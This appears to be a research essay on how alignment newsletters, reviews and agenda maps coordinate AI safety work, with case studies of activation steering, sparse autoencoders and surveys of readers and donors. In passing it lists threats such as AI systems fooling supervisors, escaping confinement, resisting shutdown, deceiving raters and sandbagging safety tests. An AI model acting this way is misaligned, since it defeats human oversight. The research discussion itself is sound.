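Changes from year to year are even harder to interpret. The estimate for tuning outputs was "1000+" in 2024 and ">500" in 2025. Both are minimums, so they are compatible with growth, decline or no change. For weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, the 2024 review estimated 10 to 50 people. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates 2 to 20. Because these ranges overlap, the agenda may have lost most of its people or stayed at a number such as 15.

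Even so, the largest differences are probably real. If the true number of people working on ambitious interpretability was half the estimate, and the true number for natural abstractions was three times the estimate, ambitious interpretability would still have had more than six times as many people.

### How many agendas address each problem?

A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had asked for a one-screen summary, perhaps a table with the alignment problems along one side. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) comes close to this. It uses David Dalrymple's list of problems and gives the number of agendas that might help with each one:

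| Problem, in brief | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool the people supervising it | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system could hack the software supervising it | 13 |
| Most goals give a system reasons to protect itself and gain resources | 8 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
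| A system with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| Decisive action to prevent a catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People may be unable to take a real part in bargains among superintelligent systems | 3 |
| A humanlike mind is not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe system first | 3 |
| Decisive action may itself require dangerous abilities | 1 |
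| Decisive action may require plans too complex for people to understand | 0 |

At face value, four times as many agendas address specifying values as address corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown. There is some independent evidence that few people worked on corrigibility. The 2023 review praised a forum discussion of it but complained that none of the participants were working on the subject.

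But six may be too low, because the same review remarked that research on helping people supervise powerful AI systems is arguably another approach to corrigibility, one that uses little theory. Whether such an agenda counts towards the six depends on how the reviewers labelled it.

The numbers at the bottom of the table partly reflect the review's scope. Decisive action against a catastrophe and competition between developers are largely matters for governments and companies, and the shallow reviews leave out governance. A funder therefore could not conclude from the zero that nobody had thought about the problem.

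The counts also don't account for size, so an agenda with one person adds as much to a problem's total as an agenda with a hundred. The totals depend on how the reviewers separated one agenda from another, and they split and merged many as they worked. If three entries on detecting deception address the same problem, merging them would lower its count by two, even if the research stayed the same. The 13 totals add up to 128 for about 70 agendas, so many agendas count towards several problems. An agenda that might help with five problems is listed five times, even if its researchers spend nearly all their time on one.

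A better measure of neglect would combine the two sets of figures to give the number of people working on each problem. The estimates are currently too rough for that, and someone would have to divide each agenda's staff among its problems.

### Why the categories fit badly

The shallow reviews arrange agendas as a tree. Each main category branches into smaller ones, and each agenda sits at the end of a branch. This makes a long document easier to navigate, but it works best when each agenda belongs in only one category.

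Many researchers and agendas did not fit into a single category. In the 2023 review, Ethan Perez appeared in the entries on attacking models to find their weaknesses, on learning by imitation and on debate. DeepMind's alignment team had no obvious place because it was pursuing several approaches at once. The review put it in a category for laboratories with miscellaneous efforts and referred readers to six other topics. Leech called such teams awkward for a classification by topic. A year later, the reviewers noticed that quite a lot of the most interesting work was under "miscellaneous". They took this as a sign that either their categories were wrong or a tree was the wrong structure.

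The reviewers kept the tree in 2025 but let people and papers appear in several places. Arb Research describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans papers and organisations in a "messy many-to-many relation". The people working on one may share a method, an aim or just a leader. Anthropic's research on circuits was a coherent agenda in this sense, whereas people who tune model outputs have no leader and hardly think of their work as an agenda. The reviewers also tried to group agendas more by type of solution and less by charismatic leader, so debate got its own entry after two years under the names of particular teams.

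Another option is to sort by motive. Nanda's overview, which he later marked as extremely out of date, has five categories based on why people do the research. One covers work that starts from a specific account of how AGI could cause a catastrophe, and another covers plans for building AGI safely, including debate, iterated amplification and Russell's assistance games. A newcomer can see from this why two people who both want safe AI might do such different work. But Nanda found that a lot of work fitted several categories, and he noted that interpretability researchers often agree on what to do next for very different reasons. Sorting them strictly by motive would separate people who could use each other's results.

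Software can sort the field without anyone choosing the categories in advance. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2022 by comparing titles and abstracts. Their method sorts articles the same way whether they come from a famous laboratory or a student no reviewer has heard of. It also gives a rough idea of which broad subjects the field writes about, but its five clusters are far too few to help someone find the other people working on debate.

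More clusters would not necessarily solve this. Similar wording is a poor sign of a similar agenda in a field where people use several names for one idea and the same technique can serve different plans. Two papers that break a model's activity into separate concepts may have nearly identical abstracts, even though one team wants a complete account of the model and the other wants to detect when it lies. The researchers may have stated their purpose only in a footnote or a grant application, or not written it down at all.

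Arb Research tried automated clustering again for the 2025 review and asked an AI system to revise the categories to fit the papers. Neither worked very well, so the team drew up the categories by hand, starting from the previous year's list. The team is considering more advanced clustering methods and structures richer than a tree. Meanwhile, the spreadsheet version is easier to re-sort than a document, and readers can search it by method if they are researchers interested in debate, say, or by problem if they are funders worried about deception.

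## How much work was duplicated or at cross-purposes?

Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment research repeats other alignment research, so the people who made the newsletter, reviews and maps did not know how much waste there was to remove. The best evidence comes from studies of science in general and a few cases that researchers documented in their own papers.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) comes closest to measuring duplicated work. It looks for simultaneous discoveries among papers from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Filtering reduced 483,809 pairs of papers to 162 candidates, and four of those pairs were on the same topic. By this measure, simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics.

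Duplicated work can be common even where famous coincidences are rare. The usual method for finding simultaneous discoveries, which *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes, treats two papers as a likely pair if later research uses them in similar ways. It cannot detect pairs of papers that hardly anyone cites, or projects that teams drop when someone else's preprint appears. Much alignment research also comes out on forums and never reaches a conference. The pairs the method finds still need checking by hand. Of 80 highly cited papers it picked out, 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those cases the same authors had spread their findings over several publications.

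Other studies measure how closely papers resemble earlier ones. *More of the same?* (2026) compared 300 papers for each year in eight fields, including machine learning, with 3,000 papers from the preceding five years, and found that more papers resembled earlier work over time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that papers by human researchers restate an earlier approach or research plan many times more often than AI-generated proposals do. But a paper that extends or re-tests an earlier result will also resemble it, so neither finding distinguishes wasted work from ordinary progress.

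### Steering models from the inside

In 2023 three teams published ways to steer a language model by changing its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. Alex Turner's team described its method in a blog post in May and in a preprint in August, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. They multiply the difference by a number that sets the strength of the steering, then add the result to the activations at one layer while the model answers a user. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love.

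In June, Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard (2023) published a similar method in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They wanted models to give truthful answers when they appear to "know" the truth but say something else. The team trained a simple classifier on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, to tell true answers from false ones. They then picked the heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifted those heads' activations in the "truthful" direction. On a test built around common misconceptions, this raised the Alpaca model's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

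In October Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, presented a broader programme for both reading and controlling what a model represents internally.

| | Turner and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public | May 2023 (blog), August (preprint) | June 2023 | October 2023 |
| Source of the steering direction | The difference between two prompts | The difference between average activations for true and false answers | Several methods, including a linear model fitted to activity on many prompts |
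| Where it acts | The model's main stream of activations, at some positions in the text | Selected attention heads, at every position | Several options, including further training |
| Main uses | Topic, sentiment and toxicity | Truthfulness | Honesty, power-seeking, memorisation and others |

Turner's and Li's teams had probably done most of their work before either could read the other's results, because only weeks separated Turner's blog post from Li's Harvard preprint. Turner and colleagues write that Li's team developed its method "independently" and that Zou's work followed theirs. The 2024 revision of Li and colleagues' paper cites Turner's blog post, but that does not show whether they had read it while developing the method. Zou and colleagues cite both earlier teams and say they add experiments on reading representations and new ways of training them.

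Other researchers had already found some steering vectors by a slower search in 2022, so none of the three teams invented them. Turner's team showed that a simple subtraction could work too. The closest overlap in 2023 was therefore the idea that one can compute a useful direction from contrasting examples, which two groups probably reached without knowing about each other.

Preventing this overlap would not have saved much. Turner's method needs as few as two prompts, while Li's needs dozens of labelled examples but can be used to choose where in the model to act. Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the direction. On their main measure, the difference between averages scored 42.3%, against 34.8% for the direction that the classifiers had learned and 31.2% for a random direction. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a 2024 follow-up by Rimsky, Gabrieli and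 colleagues, including Turner, moved closer to the Harvard method by averaging over many pairs of examples and adding the result at every position after the user's prompt.

The parallel work also gave rough confirmation that steering works, since it succeeded in different models and for different purposes. However, the papers do not show which method works better, because Turner's team mainly tested toxicity and sentiment, and Li's tested truthfulness. If the teams had known about each other in the spring, they could have agreed on a common test.

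Gavin Leech, who later wrote the first shallow review, co-authored Turner's paper. His website lists it under an earlier title, *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, and gives his contribution as 190 hours, or about five working weeks. Six other people also worked on it, so even a medium-sized paper can take several months of labour. Turner's paper was not entirely redundant, but when a project is, the field loses roughly that much work.

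### Breaking activations into features

In the second case, the methods were more similar. A neural network would be easier to understand if each neuron stood for one thing, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored a possible reason, that networks store more concepts, or "features", than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. It also listed possible ways to recover the features, including dictionary learning, which tries to express each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list.

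A team made up largely of independent researchers tried this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network with one hidden layer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained it to compress a language model's activations **x** into a set of feature strengths **c** and then reconstruct them as **x̂**. Training minimises

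‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the weight of this second term. If the method works, each feature that remains active has a meaning people can recognise. For example, one of the team's features responded only to apostrophes.

Their preprint came out in September 2023. On 4 October, Anthropic published its own paper on sparse autoencoders, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). It used essentially the same kind of network and the same two-part penalty, and both teams took their text from the same public collection, the Pile.

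The teams studied different models at very different scales. Cunningham and colleagues worked mostly on the main stream of activations in two small public models with several layers. They used between 5 and 50 million sets of activations, and one training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. They scored the features automatically and tested whether changing a few of them changed the model's answer on a simple grammatical task. Bricken and colleagues examined the 512 neurons of a single-layer model in far more detail, using 8 billion sets of activations and up to 131,072 features.

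Each paper also covered something the other lacked. When Cunningham's team applied the method to neurons of the kind Anthropic studied, many features never became active, and the team was still looking for a remedy. Anthropic had the same problem and got better results by periodically resetting the inactive features during training. Cunningham's team had shown that the method could work in models with more than one layer.

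Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that others had "independently investigated" the approach, and cited Cunningham's paper as the culmination of that work. They also used the overlap as evidence, since features that two teams find in different models are less likely to be an accident of one team's procedure. Several of their features closely matched ones that Logan Smith, a member of Cunningham's team, had reported from a different model, including a detector for German text and another for capitalised titles. Smith had also noticed many odd features that responded to only one word or word fragment. Anthropic's proposed explanation was that a short list of features combines several that a longer list would separate by context.

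The two groups knew about each other, so this case does not quite fit the definition of duplicated work. Cunningham's team thanked Adam Jermyn, a main contributor to Anthropic's paper, for feedback on earlier versions of its own paper. People with no connection to the company could also have expected the overlap. The blog post *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* remarked that Anthropic had been hinting at this line of research for the past year, though the company had published results only on toy models. Outsiders could not tell how far it had got with real models.

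Later researchers have used both papers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), for example, cites them one after the other. Hoagy Cunningham also co-authored Anthropic's larger follow-up study with Monte MacDiarmid, who had worked on Turner's steering paper. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites that study.

The overlap was particularly valuable because researchers in this field seldom set out to check one another's results. None of the alignment papers examined in a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) had been independently verified. Unplanned overlap may therefore be the only check a result gets, but it is unreliable because it happens only when several teams find a topic exciting at the same time.

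None of the three coordination tools was active in either case, so neither shows a tool failing to prevent overlap. The newsletter and Larks's reviews had stopped by then, and the first shallow review came out only after all these papers. It listed Turner and Zou under one entry and pointed readers to Li. Even without the tools, well-connected teams found one another's work within weeks or months, through blog posts, citations and requests for feedback.

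Every team in these cases also had something worth publishing. A student who spent a summer on an idea and then found it in a two-year-old forum post would probably not write a paper about it. If most duplicated work was like that, there would be almost no record of it, and the well-documented cases would make the problem look milder than it was.

### Plans that depend on different futures

Cross-purpose work is even harder to measure. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that research on AI safety and on AI ethics had split into separate communities, even though their themes overlap. But *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that this kind of analysis cannot show whether the communities' aims conflict. Groups may do compatible work without ever citing each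 other, or cite each other constantly while relying on opposite assumptions.

The best-known claim that the field was working on the wrong things came from MIRI. In 2022, Nate Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* argued that most research plans did not address a difficulty he expected to be central, which he called the "sharp left turn". He thought an AI system's abilities would at some point start to extend rapidly to many new domains, while whatever made it behave well in training would not extend with them.

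He compared AI development to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but once people became clever enough, they invented birth control. Much of what people can do now comes from culture and textbooks, which accumulated far faster than genes could change. Similarly, an AI system might gain most of its abilities from something other than the training process its developers use to correct it.

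Soares went through the plans one at a time in imagined conversations with their supporters. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. In reply, Soares raised the simpler task of building a system that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody knows how to make a system keep even that goal after its abilities increase sharply, and "truth" is much harder to define than "diamond". So he thought the plan assumed someone had already solved the hard part.

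Another plan was to train one AI system to report what another knows. Soares expected the reports to become useless when they mattered most, because the system being reported on would start using concepts that the reporting system had not learned. He doubted that John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions would succeed, but agreed that it was aimed at the actual problem. He also wanted more people to work on interpretability, although he thought researchers' goals were too modest for it to solve the problem by itself.

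In the imagined conversations, Vivek Hebbar's character argues that every correction in training teaches a system both how to get things done and what to aim for, so it could become capable and good at the same time. A character with views like those of Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah finds Soares overconfident. This character points out that evolution never tried to make people care about leaving descendants, so its failure is weak evidence about developers who do try, and a little cleverness might be enough. Soares replies that he has already considered many such ideas and expects them to fail.

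These are Soares's versions of what other people think. He drew some from real conversations, but called the one based on Ngo and Shah "fairly straw" and warned that he had probably misunderstood several of the proposals. The characters do at least show that the disagreement is over how abilities grow. Several of the plans he dismissed look reasonable if abilities grow gradually and mostly through training, but those plans could all fail together if abilities jump.

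That possibility matters because much of the field had come to rely on combining imperfect methods. Leech wrote in the 2023 review that the field's unofficial plan was to throw together a dozen techniques that work on weaker systems, and hope. He added that the large AI companies were betting heavily on using AI to help people supervise AI, which depended on AI abilities not making huge jumps. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that several layers of protection are much safer than one only if they tend to fail under different conditions. A map with 12 entries may therefore appear to show 12 independent chances of success when one false assumption would make most of them fail.

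Soares complained of neglect, not of other researchers getting in his way. He praised everyone he criticised and said it was worthwhile to attack a variety of real problems. Others have since repeated his complaint. A later forum post, *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, claims that most people in AI safety are not working on how to make a superintelligent system follow human values or instructions. It names only a few groups that are, and concedes that it is unclear which work counts.

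### Was human feedback a safety method?

Training on human feedback caused a more direct conflict. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers they would rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and AI companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. Critics in the field concluded that the method had mainly improved products, and that the commercial success had sped up the development of more dangerous systems.

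Paul Christiano, who had worked on the method at OpenAI, defended it in early 2023. He saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge for themselves. He also thought the research had sped up progress less than the critics supposed, because companies would have found other ways to make their models useful.

Some evidence supported the critics' view that human feedback does not make a model trustworthy. Li and colleagues warned that a system trained to please its raters might do best by deceiving them. They also noted that in two earlier studies such training had barely improved models' scores on the truthfulness test that Li and colleagues were using. However, they were promoting an alternative, and they acknowledged that feedback aimed specifically at truthfulness might do better. The evidence also doesn't settle the argument about speed, which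 depends on what companies would have done without human feedback.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "alignment". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* separates three aims: that a system performs its tasks reliably, that it shows good judgement in social matters, and that it does not try to take over. Human feedback could help a lot with the first two and little with the third. If so, those who call work on human feedback alignment research and those who call it product development would both be partly right.

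Progress on one aim could set back another. A model that better understands its own situation may make fewer careless mistakes, but it may also become better at deliberately doing badly on safety tests. Researchers could check for this by measuring both abilities in the same models, which would be more useful than further argument about definitions.

### Many perspectives, little convergence

A commenter on the 2023 review thought that alignment already had enough different perspectives, though they might be less independent than they looked, but that the people who held them were not converging. Some disagreements were hard to settle because nobody could yet run the decisive experiment. But often it was unclear what two people disagreed about, or whether they meant the same thing by different words.

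The commenter suggested a different kind of review, whose writer would pick one point of view and describe every agenda in terms of the assumptions it makes. This review would be openly opinionated, and it would take far more work than collecting people's own descriptions because the writer would need to understand each agenda deeply. But it could show which disagreements matter most. A newcomer can learn from a shallow review that Soares and the large AI companies have different plans, but the writer of an opinionated review would have to explain that they expect AI abilities to grow in different ways, and what follows for each plan.

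Public criticism of individual papers was also scarce. Larks mostly left weak papers out of his reviews, though he recognized that everyone who came across such a paper would then have to make the same assessment again. One published paragraph explaining why a paper's argument fails might save many readers that work. Readers also cannot tell whether a reviewer left out a paper because it was bad or because he never saw it.

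A review could directly reduce this kind of duplicated work, but reviewers had reasons to withhold criticism. In a small field, reviewers may depend on the goodwill of the people they criticise, or may want to work with them later. Shah had shared his strong criticisms only with colleagues. A quick negative judgement may also be wrong, as Shah often found when he talked to a paper's authors, and careful criticism takes far longer to write than a summary.

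A reviewer could avoid some of these problems by criticising specific claims and inviting the authors to respond. But the reviewer alone would have to put in the time and face the awkwardness, while many other people would each benefit a little, mostly without knowing it.

### Which causes could a map remove?

A map helps most when people don't know about each other's work. This can easily happen when related methods have different names, as in the steering papers, where they were called "activation addition", "inference-time intervention" and "representation engineering". Listing all three in one entry solves the problem and takes almost no effort. Relevant work may also come from people who don't call it alignment. One commenter on the 2023 review expected most of the research that eventually matters to come from fields like control theory, and thought people would recognise the connection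 only later. A map can help there only if its makers look beyond the field's usual venues.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Cunningham's team probably already knew that Anthropic was interested in dictionary learning, which a map could have shown them. To decide whether their own project was still worthwhile, they needed to know what Anthropic had found and when it would publish, and only Anthropic could tell them.

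Companies can have good reasons to withhold parts of their alignment plans. *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* asks companies to publish these plans, but accepts that they may want to leave out details that would help others build more powerful AI. It also accepts that a good but strange idea may get a bad reputation if a company has to explain it too briefly in public. It still asks for something more concrete than a promise to be careful once AGI arrives.

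Competition can lead people to continue a project after they learn that someone else is doing it. A student needs papers of their own, and a company may want tools that work on its own models. *Toy Models of Superposition* publicly described an important problem and some possible solutions, so it is not surprising that several groups tried the same solution. An agenda map would not have removed their reasons for doing so. It might have helped them divide up the models or agree on a test, but only if they wanted to cooperate.

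Some disagreements remain even when researchers have read each other's work. Soares knew the plans he criticised well enough to object to them in detail, and he had discussed some with the people who proposed them. Knowing more about who was working on what would not have changed his forecast of how AI abilities will grow.

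## Did the tools change what researchers and donors did?

An overview reduces waste only if people read it, notice an overlap or a conflict, and change their plans in a way that saves effort. There is a fair amount of evidence that people read these overviews and appreciated them, but little evidence of the later steps beyond a few remarks in comment threads.

Nobody seems to have searched the field's papers and grants for plans that changed because of an overview, so the lack of well-known cases is only weak evidence that there were none.

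### What readers said they gained

In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah listed five ways in which the newsletter might do good:

- Technical researchers learn about parts of the field outside their own.
- Newcomers build up their knowledge without needing a mentor.
- Other AI researchers think better of AI safety because they see a high standard of discussion.
- Shah and CHAI gain a reputation that gives people reason to listen to them.
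- Subscribers who don't work on long-term safety or strategy get something out of it.

He knew so little about the last benefit that he counted it as zero. He thought the first was the most important and had aimed at it from the start, but he was also least sure of it. It seemed "entirely possible" to him that the newsletter did not broaden anyone's reading and only helped reputations. He was fairly confident that it helped reputations, since he was best known for the newsletter, but that alone would not have been worth his time. His best guess was that the newsletter did a lot of good, because people in the field kept thanking him for it.

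Comments might have told Shah more, but he received very few. Apart from one CHAI colleague, readers commented on the content only about once every three or four weeks. Perhaps they used the newsletter as a reading list and had nothing to discuss. Shah thought it more likely that he was telling people things they hadn't known but immediately agreed with, and he suspected that people who agree so easily don't learn much. One reader suggested that many subscribers read the email and would never see a comment on a website, and that readers rarely felt an urgent need to correct Shah because he avoided harsh criticism. If so, comments would have been scarce whether or not the newsletter affected anyone's work.

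Some readers described how they used the newsletter. One wrote that if it disappeared, they did not know how they would find all the relevant new papers and posts. This is stronger than ordinary praise because the reader compared having the newsletter with not having it. Other replies came from people with no research plans to change. One did not work seriously on AI but skimmed the newsletter so they could catch up from the archive in a few years. Another, a self-described layperson who helped with infrastructure for technical people, read it now and then for the general trends.

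Shah attached a three-minute survey to the earlier retrospective, mainly to find out how the newsletter helped technical researchers. The survey evidently did not settle the question, since he wrote in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, published in April 2021, that he was still pretty uncertain about the newsletter's impact, as he had been two years earlier.

The 66 respondents to his survey that spring rated the newsletter 4.47 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant "Keep doing this" and 5 meant "This is amazing!" They most often said they valued it for helping them keep up with the field, especially with articles not on the Alignment Forum. Judging by the names that some respondents gave, people in the field were more likely to answer than the typical reader. So at least some researchers were learning about work they would not have seen on the Forum. But the respondents made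 up less than 3% of subscribers, and people who had lost interest in the newsletter were unlikely to fill in a survey about it.

### What professionals found useful

The host of a podcast on alignment research ran a broader survey in June and July 2022, with help from the Centre for Effective Altruism. It listed 24 resources, including books, courses, the newsletter and Larks's annual reviews. People rated each one they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). The host published each resource's average rating and its total, which is the average multiplied by the number of raters. The table compares the newsletter with conversations with alignment researchers at conferences. Where a resource ranked too low to be listed, the table gives the highest value it could have had.

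| Respondents | Newsletter, average | Newsletter, total | Conversations, average | Conversations, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.5 or less | 117 | 3.1 | 107 |
| People trying to enter the field | 2.7 or less | 76 | 3.1 | 50 or less |
| People who spend time solving alignment problems | 2.6 | 42 | 3.2 | 45 |
| People paid to do alignment research | 3.2 | 19 or less | 3.1 | 28 |

Paid researchers rated the newsletter about as highly as talking to one another, and gave only AI Safety Camp a higher average rating. This suggests that the newsletter was useful to more than just beginners. But at most six paid researchers rated it, compared with about nine who rated conversations, based on dividing the total scores by the averages. At least 45 people rated the newsletter overall.

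The sample also leaned towards people who already liked the newsletter. In July 2022 Shah advertised the survey to his own readers, describing it as the work of an outside collaborator. The podcast's host, who ran the survey, had asked many people to promote it but did not disclose running it, so that respondents would not soften their criticism of the podcast.

Larks's reviews do not appear in any of the published rankings, so either their average among all respondents was 2.5 or less, or fewer than two people rated them. The survey is not a fair test of the reviews, since it was about learning and keeping up with the field, and Larks wrote mainly for donors.

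### Looking for a changed plan

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* invited readers to use it to notice overlaps, for example by checking who else has been working on a topic after reading about a surprising new insight. Some researchers clearly expected others to search the reviews this way. Alex Altair asked the 2024 reviewers to list his agenda under its new name, "Dovetail research", because that might help people who looked for it later in the year. Another commenter, who was working on game theory without funding, described the project and asked to be added to the spreadsheet. Neither reported that anyone had found them through the review.

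When readers did point out overlaps publicly, they usually changed the map. A 2023 discussion of whether Redwood's tests and safeguards were one agenda or two ended with a new entry on the map, and none of the participants announced a change to their research.

One commenter in 2024 came closer to describing a changed plan. They had found an earlier map of AI governance invaluable when it came out in March, had since moved into technical alignment, and called it "game-changing" to have a whole field legibly in one place. They did not say that the map caused the move. Someone who reads such a map closely may already be thinking about what to work on, and might have changed direction without it.

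In the comments on the 2023 review, one reader proposed a deeper, more opinionated review of the field's disagreements. Another replied that they would consider writing one for their own reference if the shallow review did not already exist. Coordination tools are meant to prevent duplicate work in this way, but here holding back might have been a mistake. The person who had spent about 100 hours on each critique of someone else's agenda answered that deep and shallow reviews have very different purposes, so the existence of one was no reason not to write the other. The plan was tentative, so the review may have prevented nothing. But the exchange shows how an overview can discourage useful work when a reader mistakes two related projects for the same one.

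Some people have also credited these tools in writing, though mostly people making other overviews. Larsen and Lifland listed Larks's reviews among the earlier overviews related to their own. Kirchner and colleagues used newsletter summaries in a research paper, but as part of the data they analysed. It would be better evidence of coordination if researchers had changed their method after reading a summary. They might well not mention the summary, since researchers normally cite the paper they learned about and not the newsletter that led them to it.

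Forum votes and awards are even less informative about plans. Leech reported that the first shallow review received 100 karma on the Alignment Forum, which was very rare. LessWrong's moderators "curated" Larks's 2021 review, meaning that they picked it out for more readers to see. They also repeated earlier praise of the series as an amazing resource for almost anyone working on alignment. Curation can bring a post more readers, but moderators don't need evidence that the post changed anyone's work before they choose it. A commenter on Shah's 2019 retrospective said that LessWrong every so often "randomly" decided that a recent newsletter was particularly good.

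### Donors and funders

Larks's readers could act on what they learned more easily than Shah's readers could. A donor who reads a review in December can redirect the money that same evening, but a research team that discovers an overlap may have staff and commitments to consider.

Larks ended his 2021 review by asking readers to tell him if it had helped inform their donations, and to tell any organisation they gave to as a result. Most replies would have been private. The people who commented publicly wanted this kind of help but did not report a donation. One reader commented on *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (2016) that they had recently been debating exactly this problem and found the article enormously helpful. A reader of the 2021 review asked for another edition, saying that newer overviews were great but did less to help people decide where money would have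 the greatest impact.

A reader might credit the review for a donation they would have made anyway. For example, a donor who already planned to give $5,000 to MIRI might read the review, feel reassured and give the money as planned. Larks could have identified changed decisions by asking donors to record their intended choice before reading and their final choice afterwards. Because he hid his own decision in code, he could also have asked readers to record a choice just before decoding it, then counted how many switched to match his.

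The donor whose choices the reviews most clearly affected was Larks himself, as with his 2017 gift to GCRI.

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* said that, unlike Larks's reviews, it was not mainly meant to direct donations. It suggested giving to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the research training programme MATS or, for large sums, Lightspeed Grants, and noted that donors could use specialists' judgement for free. A donor who took this advice would have left the choice of agenda to those specialists, so the review could redirect money between agendas only if the specialists consulted it too.

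None of the funders who discussed the 2024 edition on Manifund mentioned a grant that the first edition had helped them make, although they had an obvious opportunity to do so. They talked about its value to newcomers instead. Nanda thought such collections were valuable to people entering the field mostly because they list the areas worth considering and give the key links. Leech had persuaded him that the previous edition got enough traffic to be worth updating. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy called the review a valuable reference "especially for newcomers". He added that it would have qualified for a programme that funds efforts to get more people into careers addressing the risks of advanced AI, support them and share knowledge. Leech had written that 80,000 Hours used the first review as a standard introduction. In 2026 he paid for a whole new edition through Manifund and described the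 series as an important resource for onboarding and making sense of the field. He disclosed that he had run past editions and that neither he nor his company would receive any of the money.

Putz's comment also describes a case in which a list did affect a grant. Austin Chen of Manifund wrote a forum post describing several projects looking for funding. Open Philanthropy learned from it that the 2024 review needed money, which led to its $5,000 grant. Putz worried that potential applicants did not know how broad Open Philanthropy's own programme was, so funders and applicants may each have lacked information about the other.

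That grant may not have made much difference to whether the review happened, since the project had other donors. But it is an unusually clear case of someone at a funder reading a list, finding a project they hadn't known about and funding it. Chen's post had an advantage over an agenda map because it gave a price and a way to pay for every project. A funder who reads in a shallow review that two people work on natural abstractions still has to find out whether they want a third person, who that would be and what it would cost.

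### Hours saved, or newcomers served?

The newsletter could have been useful to researchers without changing any of their projects. Its original purpose was to save time for Shah's colleagues at CHAI. Researchers who each search the same websites repeat one another's work, even if their projects differ. Shah wrote that the internal version proved valuable fairly quickly, and he made it public to save more people's time.

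In the first year he spent 300 to 400 hours on the newsletter that he would not otherwise have spent reading and summarising, and he put out about one issue a week. If 100 researchers read every issue, each would have had to save a net three to four hours over the year, or about four minutes an issue, to make up for his time. Someone who takes 15 minutes to read an issue would therefore need to avoid about 19 minutes of searching. That is plausible for a person who used to check several sites every week. A person who would not have searched at all saves no time, so the newsletter is worthwhile for them only if what they learn is useful.

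This calculation treats everybody's hours as equally valuable. If Shah was a more productive researcher than the average reader, the readers needed to save more than four minutes to make up for his extra hours. Those hours were comparable to all the time he had put into two of his research projects combined, including the papers, blog posts and talks.

A less favourable interpretation is that the tools mainly helped outsiders, because established researchers already knew what mattered to them from talking to colleagues. Paid researchers in the 2022 survey were more likely to recommend conversations to their peers than any other resource. On a scale where 4 meant at least an 80% chance of recommending a resource, conversations averaged 3.7 and the newsletter 3.0. Even Shah relied on personal contacts to learn of overlaps with his own project. He was confident that no AI company kept a similar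 database, partly because he knew several people at each company and thought anyone seriously planning one would have checked with him first. The teams that worked on steering and sparse autoencoders in 2023 also found one another without any of these tools.

A researcher on reward learning may hear from colleagues about every new project in that area and still miss a relevant paper on interpretability. Shah hoped mainly to help researchers keep up with work outside their own area, and the survey comments about articles outside the Alignment Forum suggest he had some success.

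Reading outside one's subfield does little to prevent duplication, because two teams are most likely to do substantially the same research when they work in the same subfield, where they need a newsletter least. It helps mainly when people in different subfields are working on the same problem under different names. Wider reading may have other benefits, such as giving a researcher a method to borrow or a reason to doubt an assumption, but these are harder to count than cancelled projects.

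Helping newcomers could improve coordination because they are the people most likely to repeat old work, with few colleagues to warn them. They can also change direction more easily than an established team. If a shallow review leads a student to choose a neglected agenda over a crowded one, the effect could last for years. The funders' comments are consistent with this, but they are about what newcomers need. Nobody has followed a group of newcomers to see which agendas they chose.

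Other resources may have served newcomers better than the newsletter. In the 2022 survey, paid researchers were most likely to recommend the AGI Safety Fundamentals course to people entering the field, with an average score of 3.7, followed by Robert Miles's videos at 3.4. The newsletter scored 2.8 or less. A course gives beginners a reading order, whereas a weekly list of new papers suits readers who can already tell why the papers matter.

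### A study that could have settled it

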